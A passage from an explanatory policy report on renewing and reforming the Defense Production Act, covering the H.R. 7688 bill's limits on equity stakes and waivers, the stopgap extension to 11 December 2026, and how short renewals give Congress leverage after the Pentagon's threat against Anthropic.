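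Both parties have complained about the act's use for energy projects. Some members objected when Biden used Title III for clean energy. In April 2026 Trump used it for natural gas pipelines, processing and storage, among other projects, and waived the normal requirements each time. The bill would bar the government from denying some kinds of Title III support because of the energy source involved. This would limit a president's ability to exclude oil and gas companies, but not to favour them.

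The bill would also abolish the waiver. In exchange, Congress would give up its right to vote on section 303 spending above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall, and would instead receive written notice once the total passed $100 million. Presidents have waived the vote so often that a notice they cannot waive may be more useful to Congress than the vote, although Congress could have kept the vote and removed the waiver.

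The bill would restrict equity purchases in response to deals such as the Pentagon's purchase of stock in MP Materials. Some members cautiously supported that investment, while others asked what legal authority the Pentagon had for it. The bill would forbid any purchase under the Act that brought the government's total holding in a company to 15% or more. Before a purchase, the Treasury secretary, who would take over the DPA Fund from the Pentagon, would have to report that the company could not raise more equity privately on reasonable terms. The government would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

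Those conditions would rule out most investments in leading AI developers, which can raise huge sums privately. In March, Liccardo put Anthropic's value at $380 billion. But by limiting equity purchases, Congress would also accept that the Act allows them, which is not clear from the current section 303.

The DPA Fund could carry over up to $2 billion a year, compared with $750 million now. This would make it easier to buy computing power, since 50,000 advanced chips would cost about $1.5 billion, which is above the current limit but below the new one.

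Grabow of the Cato Institute argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise industries they favour. H.R. 7688 would do little to address his objection, because it would add a programme of grants and price floors for critical minerals. It would, however, regulate share purchases and make a company ineligible for Title III money if the president, the vice president, a member of the Defense Production Act Committee or certain close relatives held 20% or more of it.

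### The extension to 11 December

Congress took up none of these changes when it last renewed the Act. The renewal was part of H.R. 6500, which began as a bill on duty-free imports from Africa. The Senate replaced its text with the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a stopgap funding law, and passed it 90–6 on 8 August. The House passed it on 1 September, by 370–48 according to GovCon Wire.

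Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft (2026) extends the DPA, moving its sunset date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It follows extensions for grain inspection, a Forest Service programme and Food for Peace. Funding under the signed law also ends on 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), which mentions transport and veterans' programmes but not the DPA.

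Government funding and the Act expire on the same day, so if Congress misses the deadline, the government could shut down when the Act lapses, as it did in 2025. Congress is not known to have passed a further extension by late November.

Congress could renew the Act in time through the annual defence policy law, the NDAA. In June Davidson offered all of H.R. 7688 as an addition to the House version (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The reforms would have a much better chance of passing in the NDAA than in a separate bill, because Congress passes an NDAA every year. But Trump signed last year's on 18 December. If he signed this year's on the same date, the Act would lapse for a week unless another law extended it.

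Another stopgap funding law would be simpler and would probably contain another clean extension. Passing H.R. 7688 on its own looks much less likely. The bill has been on the House calendar since 15 April, and nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. If it has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

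The election has changed what each side would gain from a long or short extension. A renewal to September 2031 would give Trump the powers for the rest of his term without another scheduled vote. An extension to the spring of 2027 would expire when Democrats control both chambers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who called the threat to Anthropic extortion, is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, and a proposal like Liccardo's would probably pass the House committee that rejected his in March.

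Democrats therefore have a reason to prefer a short extension, even though those on the House committee voted for a five-year one. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, but Trump would have a reason to compromise because his administration relies on the Act for minerals and energy and uses rated orders throughout its weapons programmes.

### Short extensions as a check

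Since the lapse of autumn 2025, Congress has renewed the Act three times in less than ten months:

| Law | Signed | New expiry date | Main purpose of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| P.L. 119-37 | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | To end a government shutdown |
| P.L. 119-60 | 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 | To set annual defence policy |
| H.R. 6500 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | To fund the government and extend many programmes |

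Short extensions let Congress respond to events sooner. No renewal deadline fell while Biden's AI order was in force, but the Senate faced a deadline to vote on the Act less than six months after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. A senator who wanted to stop a president from repeating the threat could use that deadline as leverage.

The vote gave senators little chance to express a view on the threat. Anyone who wanted the Act's powers to expire would have had to vote against funding the government, and the 90 who voted yes may have held any view of the Pentagon's conduct. The House had even less room to change the Act. The Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows that the House took up the package under a motion to suspend the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments.

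The few party leaders and committee chairs who assemble such a package have more influence. They can privately refuse to include an extension unless it comes with a new condition. A short deadline gives them more chances to bargain, but only if they care enough about the DPA to risk delaying everything else in the law. Nothing in the three packages shows that any of them cared that much.

H.R. 6500 also barred the use of defence funds to start new production or raise production rates above the previous year's levels. This restriction probably affected weapons makers more than the sunset date did. The Pentagon could still put a missile order first in the queue.

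Frequent extensions may have made reform less likely. H.R. 7688 had unanimous support in committee, and the House could have voted on it at any time after April. But members knew that a funding law could extend the existing powers past the next deadline, so they did not have to agree on new ones. A later deadline would mean fewer votes on the Act, while a separate vote on the Act would make members decide whether to change it.
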